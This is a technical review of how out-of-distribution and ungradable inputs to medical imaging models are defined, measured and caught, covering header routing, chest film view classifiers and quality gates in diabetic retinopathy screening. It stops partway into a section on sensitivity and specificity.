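# Detecting out-of-distribution and ungradable inputs to medical imaging models

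## What can be wrong with an input, and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in medical imaging means spotting images that differ from a model's training data in a way that may make the model's answer unreliable. The model is typically a neural network that sorts X-rays, scans or microscope slides by disease. A detector gives each image a number, the OOD score, and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. The system can then abstain, which means withholding the model's answer, usually so that a person reads the image. A related check looks for ungradable images, which are of the right kind but too poor in quality to be used to answer the clinical question.

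Images are in-distribution (ID) if they resemble the data used to train and validate the model. A model's reported accuracy normally comes from ID images and is little guide to how it performs on others. Without an added check, a chest X-ray model will return a chest diagnosis for an image of a knee. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) therefore argue in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* that a safe diagnostic system should withhold its diagnosis on cases outside the range for which it has been validated.

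### Why a classifier always answers

A classifier computes one raw number, called a logit, for each class it knows. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so with logits z_1 to z_K, class k gets

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

These probabilities add up to 1 for any image. Take a model with two classes, lung opacity (a whitish patch in the lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Logits of 3 and 0 give lung opacity a probability of 95%, and so do logits of −7 and −10, because the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. An image with hardly any evidence for either disease can therefore get the same 95% as one that clearly shows lung opacity. The model has no "none of these" class, and softmax confidence, the largest of the probabilities, is a poor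 substitute for one.

Some chest X-ray models have a separate yes-or-no output for each finding, and all of those can be low at once. This doesn't help much in detecting a bad input, because low outputs for every finding already mean that the chest looks clear.

Ordinary training doesn't teach a classifier to recognize when an input belongs to none of its classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-dog classifier applied to an airplane. The classifier learns whatever traits separate cats from dogs, and if the airplane has some of them, it may label the airplane with high confidence. They also trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The network's features (the numbers it computes to represent an image) overlapped heavily for dogs and cats, since training had not required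 it to separate the two. A detector based on distance from the training features did barely better than chance.

The same thing happens with medical images. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a classifier to identify the surgical instrument in frames from human gallbladder operations. The mean confidence of its "grasper" predictions was 79% on ID frames and 94% on frames of robotic instruments operating on pigs.

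Li and colleagues conclude that confidence is the wrong measure for detecting OOD inputs. Low confidence means that the known labels are hard to choose between, which also happens with an ordinary but ambiguous image. They call detecting OOD inputs with such classifiers misspecified. That seems too strong as practical advice, since Cao and colleagues found that many detectors, including some built on classifiers, catch crude errors. But Li and colleagues are right that nothing in the training objective guarantees that a classifier can detect OOD inputs.

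### Five bad inputs

Cao and colleagues trained a model to recognize ten findings in a public collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. They held back four other findings, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Suppose a hospital runs a similar model for frontal chest X-rays, and it receives five bad inputs.

A far-OOD (far out-of-distribution) input is clearly unlike the training data. For example, someone might pick the wrong file and give a chest X-ray model a knee X-ray, for which no chest diagnosis can be right.

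A lateral chest film, taken from the side, is a covariate shift. The diseases to be recognised stay the same, and only the look of the image changes. If x is the image and y is its label, p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, does not. A frontal film from a newly bought machine is also a covariate shift, but usually a much milder one, and the model may well still label it correctly.

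A sharp frontal chest film of a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), taken on the usual machine, is a semantic shift because it shows a condition absent from training. The model can report ten findings, and pneumothorax is not one of them. The film otherwise looks like any other chest film, so it is also the standard example of near-OOD, an input that closely resembles the training data but differs in content.

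The last film is blurred. It is a frontal chest film from the usual machine, and the patient has a disease that the model covers. If the blur hides what the doctor wanted to know, the film is ungradable.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work, so they proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of detectors on everyday photographs. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its images and labels fall where the reference distribution has practically none. By this definition, a car is OOD for a collection of animal pictures. The film from the new machine is harder to classify because it may overlap heavily with the old films. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that nobody can fix an absolute boundary for OOD in advance, because doing so would presuppose a perfect detector.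 In practice, researchers declare certain datasets or image types OOD and test against those.

### Ungradable is not the same as OOD

A blurred film is an OOD input only if blur was rare or absent in the training data. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists poor image quality as a source of covariate shift, which is right if the training films were all good. But if one training film in ten was blurred, a detector that measures resemblance to the training data should give a blurred film a low OOD score, and that score would be correct even though the film is useless.

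An image can also be OOD but gradable. Hong and colleagues count a chest film with an implant as OOD for a model trained only on films without implants. Such a film can be sharp, and a radiologist may have no trouble reading it.

The two problems also call for different remedies. Hong and colleagues separate uncertainty that comes from the data themselves, such as noise, from uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. More training data can reduce only the latter. If the problem is a new machine, adding its films to the training set may solve it. But if blur hides a nodule, training on blurred films won't reveal it, and someone has to retake the X-ray.

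Whether an image is ungradable also depends on the question. A film too blurred to show a small nodule might still show a large effusion. Research on everyday photographs mostly does without the concept of ungradability. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count blurry pictures of dogs as in-distribution and hold that a model should still classify them as dogs. That is reasonable for dogs, but blurring an X-ray may make the patient's disease impossible for anyone to identify from the image, even though the disease hasn't changed.

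### The dispute over categories

Nearly everyone classifies an unseen disease as a semantic shift, but schemes differ on how to classify a change of modality, meaning the imaging technique.

Hong and colleagues consider a model that distinguishes lung opacity from pleural effusion on chest X-rays. It receives a chest X-ray with poor contrast and a slice from a CT scan, both from patients with lung opacity. Because the model knows this label, both images count as covariate shifts in a scheme that has only covariate and semantic shift. But the X-ray shares many features with the training images and the model may still classify it correctly, while the CT slice is not comparable to the training images at all.

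Their remedy is a third category. They list seven things that can change and sort them as follows:

| Type of shift | What has changed |
|---|---|
| Contextual | Modality; area of the body |
| Semantic | Class of target, such as the disease |
| Covariate | Imaging view; image quality; acquisition protocol and pre-processing; cohort (for example, children instead of adults) |

The knee X-ray is now a contextual shift, along with every non-medical image. This classification is useful in practice because each type of shift suggests its own response. Hong and colleagues would reject contextual shifts, because any prediction on them is meaningless. They would have a physician label semantic shifts and use them to update the model. They think covariates should already vary within the training set, so that the model learns to handle the variation.

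Gutbrod and colleagues grant that this is more precise but don't adopt it, because it leaves out some semantic shifts, such as a change of species. Their own data include this shift, when a model for human tumour cells receives cells from dogs. One could perhaps class the dog cells under "cohort", but they would then count only as a covariate shift. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore keep near-OOD and far-OOD, and add that a change of context counts as near-OOD if it is large enough to be expected to make the classifier unreliable.

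Applying the rule takes judgement. Their brain model separates healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease on T1-weighted MRI scans. T2-weighted scans, another type of MRI, count as covariate-shifted ID. CT scans of people from the same study count as near-OOD because brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT, even though the same labels still apply.

Other benchmarks define near-OOD and far-OOD differently. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the predecessor of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, limited near-OOD to purely semantic shifts and required far-OOD to also have an obvious covariate shift. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), near-OOD means classes held out from the same dataset, and far-OOD means a change of modality. *MARVEL* (2026) extends near-OOD to a new device, a new body region and even a new technique, so a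 cross-sectional OCT scan of the eye is near-OOD for a model of retinal photographs. Its far-OOD inputs are everyday photographs.

| Change from the training data | Hong and colleagues | Gutbrod and colleagues | *Diffusion Trajectories* | *MARVEL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New device, same kind of image | Covariate | Covariate-shifted ID | No category | Near-OOD |
| New modality | Contextual | Covariate-shifted ID or near-OOD | Far-OOD | Near-OOD |
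| Everyday photograph | Contextual | Not used | Not used | Far-OOD |

A "near-OOD result" from one paper may thus describe images that another paper would call far-OOD or even ID. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found the meanings of the labels too varied to sort by, so they called a dataset near-OOD if detectors did badly on it. This makes near-OOD images hard to detect by definition. Resemblance to ID images also does not always predict difficulty. Anthony and colleagues found that, for a model of skin lesions, many detectors caught red ink marks more easily than black ones, although red is closer to the colour of the lesions.

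The naming reflects a disagreement about what a detector is for. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detection in everyday photographs, argues that it should flag only semantic shifts, since a classifier should be able to handle a covariate shift. Gutbrod and colleagues answer that medical training data are often scarce, so robustness may be out of reach and flagging the shifted image may do more good. Their view seems the better default for medicine, at least until someone has validated the model on the new machine, although the detector will also flag images on which the model would have been right. Predicting whether the model's answer is wrong, whatever the cause, is a separate goal called failure detection.

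### AUROC and FPR@95

Suppose a detector scores 20 ordinary chest films, and they happen to get 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. The five bad inputs get these scores (all numbers made up):

| Input | OOD score |
|---|---|
| Knee X-ray | 90 |
| Lateral view | 45 |
| New machine | 18.5 |
| Blurred film | 12.5 |
| Pneumothorax | 6.5 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input scores above a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counted as half. The knee and the lateral view each score above all 20 ordinary films, the film from the new machine above 18, the blurred film above 12 and the pneumothorax above 6. The bad input therefore scores higher in 76 of the 5 × 20 = 100 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.76. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank bad inputs as more normal than ordinary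 ones, as softmax confidence did with the pig operations. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

AUROC needs no threshold, but a working system does. FPR@95 (false positive rate at 95%) is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) uses this definition. Lower is better. In the example, 95% of 20 films is 19, so the detector flags anything that scores above 19. It catches the knee and the lateral view but accepts the other three OOD inputs, so the FPR@95 is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

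Both numbers depend on which inputs count as OOD. Under the rule in *COOkeD*, the lateral view, the new machine and the blurred film count as ID, and only the knee and the pneumothorax remain OOD. Each input keeps its score, but the detector now ranks 29 of the 46 OOD–ID pairs correctly, and the AUROC falls to 0.63. The FPR@95 improves to 50%, because the new threshold accepts 22 of the 23 ID films and one of the two OOD inputs.

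Neither number depends on how common bad inputs are. In the three benchmarks of Gutbrod and colleagues, a shifted or OOD dataset holds on average between 3 and 59 times as many images as the ID test set, whereas a clinic would expect mostly ID images. An AUROC measured on a benchmark carries over to the clinic, but it doesn't show how many false alarms staff will face for each bad input detected.

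Papers also differ on which class they call positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an early and much-used reference for these metrics, treats ID images as positive, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector misses, as in the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so a false positive is a good film wrongly flagged, and the 95% refers to the bad inputs caught. With only five bad inputs, catching 95% means catching all five, so the threshold must drop below 6.5, and the detector then flags 14 of the 20 ordinary films. The same scores therefore give an FPR@95 of 70% instead of 60%. AUROC is the same under either convention, provided the score is reversed when the classes are swapped.

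Some papers mix the two conventions. Gutbrod and colleagues call OOD the positive class, then define FPR@95 as the false positive rate when 95% of the ID data are correctly classified. Taken literally, this rate would be 5% for every detector, because the false positives are the remaining ID data. Their near-OOD averages range from about 12% to 93%, so they must have measured something else, but it is unclear from the definition whether they measured OOD inputs accepted or ID inputs flagged.

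## Checking body part, modality and view before the model runs

Of the five bad inputs, the knee X-ray and the lateral chest film should be the easiest to stop before the chest model runs. Software can look for a wrong body part or view in the DICOM header, which is the metadata stored with the image, and in the image itself. DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) is the standard file format for medical images.

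### Routing by the header

An image file's header has fields for the modality, the body part examined and the side of the body, and free-text descriptions of the study and of each series of images. A program called a router compares some of these fields with a rule and sends matching images to a model. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* (Hawkins, Olson and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules for three models at the University of California, San Francisco. An image went to the hip fracture model if its file type was computed radiography (a form of digital X-ray), its Study Description was "PELVIS" and its Station Name matched one of the pilot scanners.

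That rule does not depend on what the image shows, so Hawkins and colleagues had a staff member check the quality and relevance of each hip X-ray before the results reached the radiologists. The check took about a minute per exam, which was manageable for 200 exams in 13 weeks but would be a lot of work in a busy department.

Vendors also publish input requirements that a router can enforce. For its chest X-ray product, *qXR*, Qure.ai's page lists a frontal chest view, one of four X-ray modality codes, a patient older than six and an image of at least 1440 by 1440 pixels.

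Software also needs the header to display the image correctly. Some X-ray files carry the code MONOCHROME1, which means their stored brightness values are inverted. *MIRROR* (2026), a paper on a radiology reporting system, points out that if software ignores this code, the model receives a photographic negative.

### How often the header is wrong

Many DICOM fields are empty. In *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research*, Iancu, Bauer and colleagues (2025) processed 151,090 studies from one year at a German university hospital. The modality field was consistently present, but Body Part Examined was missing from 24% of the image series. The side of the body was missing from 46% of knee series and 88% of hand series. In the database described in *Building RadiologyNET*, Body Part Examined was empty in 59.4% of cases.

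A wrong header value is more dangerous than an empty one, because a router will act on it. In *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists checked body-part labels taken from headers and changed 3.9% of 297,846 labels at one hospital and 12.8% of 91,490 at another. They also changed the view label on 3.3% of the first hospital's chest films. The error rate for body-part labels differed threefold between the two hospitals, so a rate measured at one site does not reliably predict the rate at another.

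The free-text Series Description is also unreliable. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) reports that it named a view for only 56.5% of 22,274 films. Relying on it would have labelled 364 lateral films as frontal, or 2.9% of the films with a named view.

Some of these errors come from good practice. Iancu and colleagues explain that staff may pick a scanner protocol meant for another body part because it gives a better image of the patient, which can put the wrong body part in the header. *Automated Classification of Body MRI Sequence Type Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) describes scanners that fill in default values, only some of which busy technologists correct. One field may then indicate a brain MRI and another an abdominal MRI. A single label can also be too coarse even when it is correct. *A simple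 and effective approach for body part recognition on CT scans* (2025) notes that a CT scan labelled "abdomen" also shows ribs and spine.

Five radiology societies conclude in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that header data are often insufficient for routing, and that using AI to identify what a scan contains from the images is more robust. A system can also run both checks in sequence. The one in *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting*, which screens CT scans for fatty liver, first looks for a procedure code for a scan without contrast dye, then verifies from the images that there is no dye, and finally checks the slice thickness.

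Checking the header before the pixels makes sense, since the header is quick to read and the pixels can reveal a wrong label. But the pixel check only covers images that the header rule lets through. A chest film labelled "abdomen" never reaches the chest model, so the patient gets no AI reading. A missing reading is safer than a false diagnosis, though staff may not notice it.

### Classifying body part and view from the pixels

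Mitsuyama and colleagues trained two neural networks for these checks. One sorts X-rays into head, neck, chest, incomplete chest (part of a lung is cut off), abdomen, pelvis and extremities. The other identifies a chest X-ray's rotation and whether its view is lateral, PA (frontal, with the beam passing from back to front) or AP (frontal, with the beam passing from front to back). All the tests below used images from sources that had not supplied training data for the network being tested.

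| Task | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Body part, second hospital | 91,490 | 98.5% |
| Body part, public collection of limb X-rays | 40,005 | 98.6% |
| View of chest film | 87,510 | 98.5% |
| Rotation of chest film | 87,510 | over 99.9% |

At the second hospital, the network was wrong about 1.5% of the time, compared with 12.8% for the header. The rotation result comes from films the researchers had rotated at random. They also report a figure of 99.3%, possibly from a separate test on films in their original orientation.

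Many of the remaining errors are understandable. The first network sometimes labelled a chest film "abdomen" if it included the upper abdomen. The second tended to label a PA film AP if the heart was large, because AP films make the heart look bigger, but this hardly matters for a model that accepts both frontal views. The second network also labelled some frontal films of patients with a strongly curved spine as laterals, and a gate would wrongly reject those. It separated laterals from all other films with 99.8% accuracy, making roughly 175 errors in a set with 9,326 laterals. Even if every error was a missed lateral, a gate would have accepted only about 2% of the laterals.

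Accuracy for incomplete chests was also 99.8%, but only 655 of the 91,490 films belonged to this category, so a network that never used it would have scored 99.3%. The 0.2% error rate amounts to about 180 films, which is large compared with 655. The AUROC of 0.99 is better evidence that the network can recognise a cut-off lung, but it doesn't show how many such films a gate would catch in practice.

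CT is harder because one study contains many series. Wen, Quinsten and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization*, built a system that finds body regions on the scout image, a flat overview taken before the scan. Other networks then check for contrast dye and identify the type of image reconstruction. The headers lacked contrast information for 42.9% of the 963 series processed at their own hospital. When they used the system to select series for three clinical uses, 217 of the 222 selected (97.7%) met the criteria.

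On an external public dataset, though, the system found no body region in 62 of 175 non-lateral scout images (35.4%) and didn't process the corresponding scans. The good accuracy figures for that dataset cover only the remaining scans. Returning no answer is a safe way to fail, but if the system skipped a third of a hospital's scans, staff would soon go back to selecting them by hand.

### The AutoQC pipeline

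Selby and colleagues built AutoQC, the most complete set of checks for chest films. They designed it to clean up large collections before model training, but several of its tools perform checks that are also needed before a model runs on a new film. Their data came from 39 centres in seven countries, and they kept 21,862 of 65,149 films, one per patient. They developed the tools on collections from the United Kingdom and Spain and tested them on three others. A trainee radiologist labelled the films under the supervision of an experienced colleague.

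AutoQC first applies the brightness conversion specified in the header, which made films from different manufacturers more alike. Later tools correct inverted brightness, remove text, crop borders, and check the film's proportions, view and rotation. Others score image quality and look for pacemakers. A trade-press summary, *Enhancing Chest Radiograph Quality Control with Automation*, reports high sensitivity and specificity for lateral views, wrong proportions and misoriented films. Selby and colleagues give these results for other tools:

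| Tool | Result |
|---|---|
| Text removal | Removed all text from 88.5% of films and some from 2.3%; failed on 0.4%; the rest had none |
| Cropping | Cropped 57.2% of 7,556 films, none of them wrongly |
| Proportions | Best limits for the aspect ratio were 0.85 and 1.48 |
| Quality score | Caught 34.0% of poor films; passed 96.7% of good ones |

In 0.47% of films, the text-removal tool misidentified jewellery or metal on clothing as text and painted over part of the lungs.

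The quality score missed two thirds of the poor films, mostly ones with scratches or missing pixels, which were common in one of the test collections. When Selby and colleagues left those films out, the score caught every remaining poor film, including blurred and low-contrast ones. A hospital can therefore rely on that 100% detection rate only if it knows that its films have no defects other than those the score was designed to measure.

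They also tested whether a view classifier depends on the text printed on films. A network trained on the original films got significantly worse at recognising frontal views when the text was removed, while networks trained without text did well either way. The first network had evidently learned to use the text as a shortcut. A classifier that relies on text is a weak check on the header, because a technologist who enters the wrong view may also put the wrong marker on the film.

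The full pipeline takes about 17 seconds per film on 100 processors and a graphics card. That is acceptable for cleaning a dataset but slow for checking each film before a live model runs, although such a check wouldn't need every tool in the pipeline.

### Detectors that need no examples of wrong images

The classifiers above learn from labelled examples of each body part and view. *FRODO* (Çallı, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to do without such examples. The team used only an ordinary network that they had trained on 38,353 frontal chest films to detect emphysema. They recorded the network's features for those films and scored each new image by its Mahalanobis distance from them, which accounts for how much the features normally vary.

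The test used 21,176 frontal films and 14,821 bad inputs, which included lateral films, other body parts, very noisy films and films missing much of the lungs. The method's AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.80 for softmax confidence. Features from the middle of the network worked best. At a threshold that caught 99% of the bad inputs, the method missed only lateral films, and it caught 90% of those. If the 99% and 90% figures refer to the same threshold, laterals made up only about a tenth of the bad inputs, and the AUROC mostly reflects performance on easier images.

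The ordinary films came from a public American collection and the unsuitable ones from the researchers' own hospital in the Netherlands. Some of the measured distance may therefore reflect the hospital rather than the body part or view, as Çallı and colleagues acknowledge. The frontal films that the method wrongly rejected often showed foreign objects or artefacts. These false alarms would probably be most common among very ill patients, who tend to have tubes and wires in the picture.

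In *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025) trained a generative adversarial network on frontal films. Such a network learns to produce artificial images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. For each new film, they searched for the closest artificial image, then tested statistically whether the two images had the same distribution of values. A network trained only on frontal films should reproduce lateral ones poorly.

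At its best setting, the method was 97.5% accurate and caught 95% of laterals. Simple edge detection reached 83% and a comparison of brightness histograms 73.5%. But the result depends heavily on how close a copy the search must find before the test runs. Karimi and colleagues write that accuracy stays above 92.5% as this threshold varies, yet their table shows it falling to 82.5% when the threshold moves from 0.15 to 0.20. When frontal films were the bad inputs instead, the best threshold was 0.40 and accuracy was 92.5%. Finding the right threshold takes examples of the wrong view, and those same examples could train an ordinary classifier. Such a classifier did better for Mitsuyama and colleagues, though on different films.

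### Whether the check needs deep learning

*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by employees of the medical AI company VUNO, asks whether a neural network is necessary at all. The task was to separate fundus photographs (colour pictures of the back of the eye) from other images, such as chest X-rays, brain MRI and other kinds of eye scan. The simpler method computes 39 hand-designed measurements, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark, and feeds them to a set of 100 decision trees. Its rival was ResNet-18, a small standard network. Both had an AUROC of 1.000 at every image size. Accuracy on the external test set and total time on an ordinary processor were as follows:

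| Image size (trees / network) | Accuracy, trees | Accuracy, network | Time, trees | Time, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full / 512 × 512 | 98.8% | 100.0% | 396 ms | 229 ms |
| Half / 256 × 256 | 98.5% | 100.0% | 119 ms | 197 ms |
| Quarter / 128 × 128 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 50 ms | 188 ms |
| Eighth / 64 × 64 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 31 ms | 183 ms |

The VUNO team concludes that the trees are as accurate as the network and up to six times faster. The speed advantage comes mostly from including loading time in the measurement. At the smallest size, loading the image and the model takes 173 of the network's 183 milliseconds, but a hospital server would normally keep the model in memory. Without loading, the network takes 10 milliseconds and the trees take 16.

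The accuracy figures also need care because only 597 of the 15,234 external images were fundus photographs, so a model that always answered "not fundus" would score 96%. Two of the four external datasets (skin photographs and endoscopy images) also appear in the list of training sources, although the paper describes the external set as unseen.

Still, the main finding is believable. A fundus photograph is a round, reddish picture on a black background, and few other medical images look like that. Frontal and lateral chest films look much more alike, which is probably why simple edge detection did so poorly for Karimi and colleagues. Whether a simple check is enough depends on how closely the expected wrong images resemble the right ones.

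### Closed lists and open-ended detectors

Like the diagnostic model, a body-part classifier such as Mitsuyama and colleagues' network assigns every image to one of its classes, so an MRI slice or a photograph of a rash passes the check if the network labels it "chest". The modality field in the header can catch some of these images, since it was the one field that Iancu and colleagues found reliably filled in. Mitsuyama and colleagues also trained their network without children's X-rays or films that show both trunk and limbs.

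A classifier is hard to outperform on the errors it was trained to label, and staff can use its labels to decide what to do. A film labelled "upside down" needs to be rotated, and one labelled "lateral" needs to be replaced with the frontal film from the same visit. With an open-ended detector like FRODO, staff can't tell from a high score whether the film is of a knee or has a necklace in it.

An open-ended detector offers some protection against mistakes that nobody thought to list, but it misses more of the wrong images that look nearly right, such as laterals, and rejects some good films because they are unusual. The fundus check is partly open-ended. It learned from a list of foreign images, but its most influential measurements describe the fundus photograph itself, so it may well reject kinds of image that were never on the list.

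A gate for a chest model could reasonably combine the header for modality, a classifier for body part, view and rotation, and an open-ended detector with a lenient threshold for everything else. This would stop the knee X-ray and nearly all lateral films. The pneumothorax film would most likely pass, because its header is correct and it shows a whole chest, upright and from the front.

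## Quality gates in retinal screening

A blurred image can pass checks on body part and view. Stopping it requires a quality gate, a check before the diagnostic model that accepts an image, rejects it or asks for a retake. The best-documented examples come from screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. The disease is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Staff photograph the back of each eye, a person or an AI system looks for damage, and patients with more than mild disease usually go to an eye specialist. "Ungradable" is one of the formal results a patient can get.

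### What graders require

England's NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme, in guidance updated in March 2026, asks for two 45-degree photographs of each eye. One is centred on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision in the middle of the macula, and the other on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Both landmarks must lie more than two disc diameters from the edge of the picture. The first photograph must also show the small third-generation branches of the blood vessels in the macula, and the second must show the fine vessels on the disc.

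Graders can judge a photograph's focus by the retinal vessels. Healthy eyes have them too, so if a grader can't see them, small signs of disease would probably be invisible as well. Under NHS Scotland's *Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Grading Scheme* (2021), a photograph is clear enough if a grader could identify any disease that needs referral.

In England a human grader looks at every set of photographs, including inadequate ones. If the grader sees signs that call for referral, the patient is referred whatever the image quality. An inadequate set without such signs gets a "U" grade instead of an all-clear, so poor photographs can establish disease but can't rule it out.

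Before accepting a poor set of images, the screener may reposition the patient, switch the camera to its small-pupil setting, photograph around a cloudy area and check that colleagues followed the rules on pupil-widening drops. After a U grade, the patient may get a new appointment, an examination at a slit lamp (a microscope with a narrow beam of light) or a hospital referral.

### Training a classifier on quality labels

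An automatic gate can learn from graders' labels. *Evaluation of Retinal Image Quality Assessment Networks in Different Color-spaces* (2019) introduced EyeQ, the best-known public set of these labels. Two experts checked 28,792 photographs for blur, uneven lighting, low contrast and artefacts, and assigned one of three labels to each photograph.

| Label | Meaning | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Good | No such defects; any signs of disease are clearly visible | 16,818 (58%) |
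| Usable | Some defects, but the photograph still supports a diagnosis | 6,434 (22%) |
| Reject | Even an ophthalmologist could not give a full and reliable diagnosis, or the disc or macula is invisible | 5,540 (19%) |

A quality classifier is trained like a disease classifier, by adjusting the network to raise the probability of the label the experts chose. The EyeQ team combined several networks, each given the photograph in a different colour encoding. *Diagnostic Quality Assessment of Fundus Photographs* (2023) added heat maps of the areas that influenced the decision, which might help an operator see what to fix. Unlike a typical OOD detector, a quality classifier can catch blur that was common in the disease model's training data.

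The weak point of quality gates is their labels. *Diagnostic Quality Assessment of Fundus Photographs* gives a working rule of "Reject" when defects cover more than 20% of the retina, but a small blur over the fovea can hide more than a large one at the edge. Some of the rejected photographs in EyeQ have a disease grade from their original collection, so someone could evidently read them. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019), individual readers called between 3% and 27% of photographs ungradable, and the retina specialist rejected fewer than the optometrist and the general ophthalmologist did.

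A classifier can at least judge gradability consistently. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm with regional graders in Thailand. When the two disagreed on whether a photograph was gradable, adjudicators sided with the algorithm in 71% of sampled cases.

### The IDx-DR trial

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR to detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy without a clinician reading the images, the first such authorisation for AI in any field of medicine. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The company that makes IDx-DR funded the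 trial.

The quality gate has separate detectors for the area of retina shown, focus, colour balance and exposure. It checks two photographs of each eye and reports within seconds whether they are good enough. If they aren't, it indicates whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. If the operator's first three attempts fail, the patient receives drops that widen the pupils, and the operator gets three more.

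Specialists at a reading centre completed a reference diagnosis for 852 participants. The quality gate rejected 33 of them (3.9%), ten of whom had more than mild disease. Among the 819 who received a result, 65% passed on the first attempt and 24% needed dilating drops. Most of those given drops then passed on the first attempt.

The low rejection rate therefore depends heavily on the drops. If everyone who needed them had counted as rejected, the rate would have been about 26.5%.

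### Google's system in Thai clinics

Google's system was used in worse conditions at 11 clinics in Thailand, where Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists. A reading could take up to ten weeks, while the system could in principle deliver one in ten minutes.

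In real-life tests, Google's diabetic blindness model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any below a set standard, but the nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily miss work. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing rejected photographs. Retakes were slow because each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

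During the study, the team changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records, and patients were no longer referred automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). These accounts don't report how many of the rejected images the specialists could read, so it is hard to tell how many rejections came from an overly strict gate and how many from bad photographs.

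### Rejection rates in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies do compare AI gates with human judgement, and the gates err in both directions.

Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a sample from more than 600,000 patients screened with ARDA, Google's retinal system. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, ran IDx-DR at a German diabetes centre without pupil-dilating drops. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested RetinaLyze in ten Danish general practices, also without drops. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) covers a community health centre in India.

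| Study | No answer from the AI | Ungradable according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Brant and colleagues | 20.9% of photographs | 13.1% |
| Poschkamp and colleagues | 33.3% of patients | 29.1% |
| Krogh and colleagues | No photographs | 18.6% |
| *Real-World Evaluation* | 4 of 686 eyes | 50 of 686 eyes |

In the German study, 7.8% of patients lacked the photographs that IDx-DR needs, and the gate rejected a further 25.5%. This rejection rate is close to the 26.5% estimated above for the American trial without drops, so the gate itself may have performed similarly in both places. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found ungradable rates of 3% to 24% for older deployments.

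ARDA rejected at least 351 photographs that the human graders could read. The real disagreement may be larger, because Brant and colleagues kept only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus. This probably removed borderline cases.

The gates in the last two rows barely worked. Krogh and colleagues' accuracy analysis included 62 photographs that people considered ungradable. RetinaLyze gave 58 of them an all-clear, and two of those eyes had retinopathy. Two is a small number, but a patient who gets an all-clear has no reason to seek another examination.

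### Accuracy with and without the rejected patients

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Both depend on how researchers count patients who get no answer. Let Se and Sp be the sensitivity and specificity among patients who get an answer. Let d be the share of people with the disease who get no answer, and h the share of people without it who get no answer.

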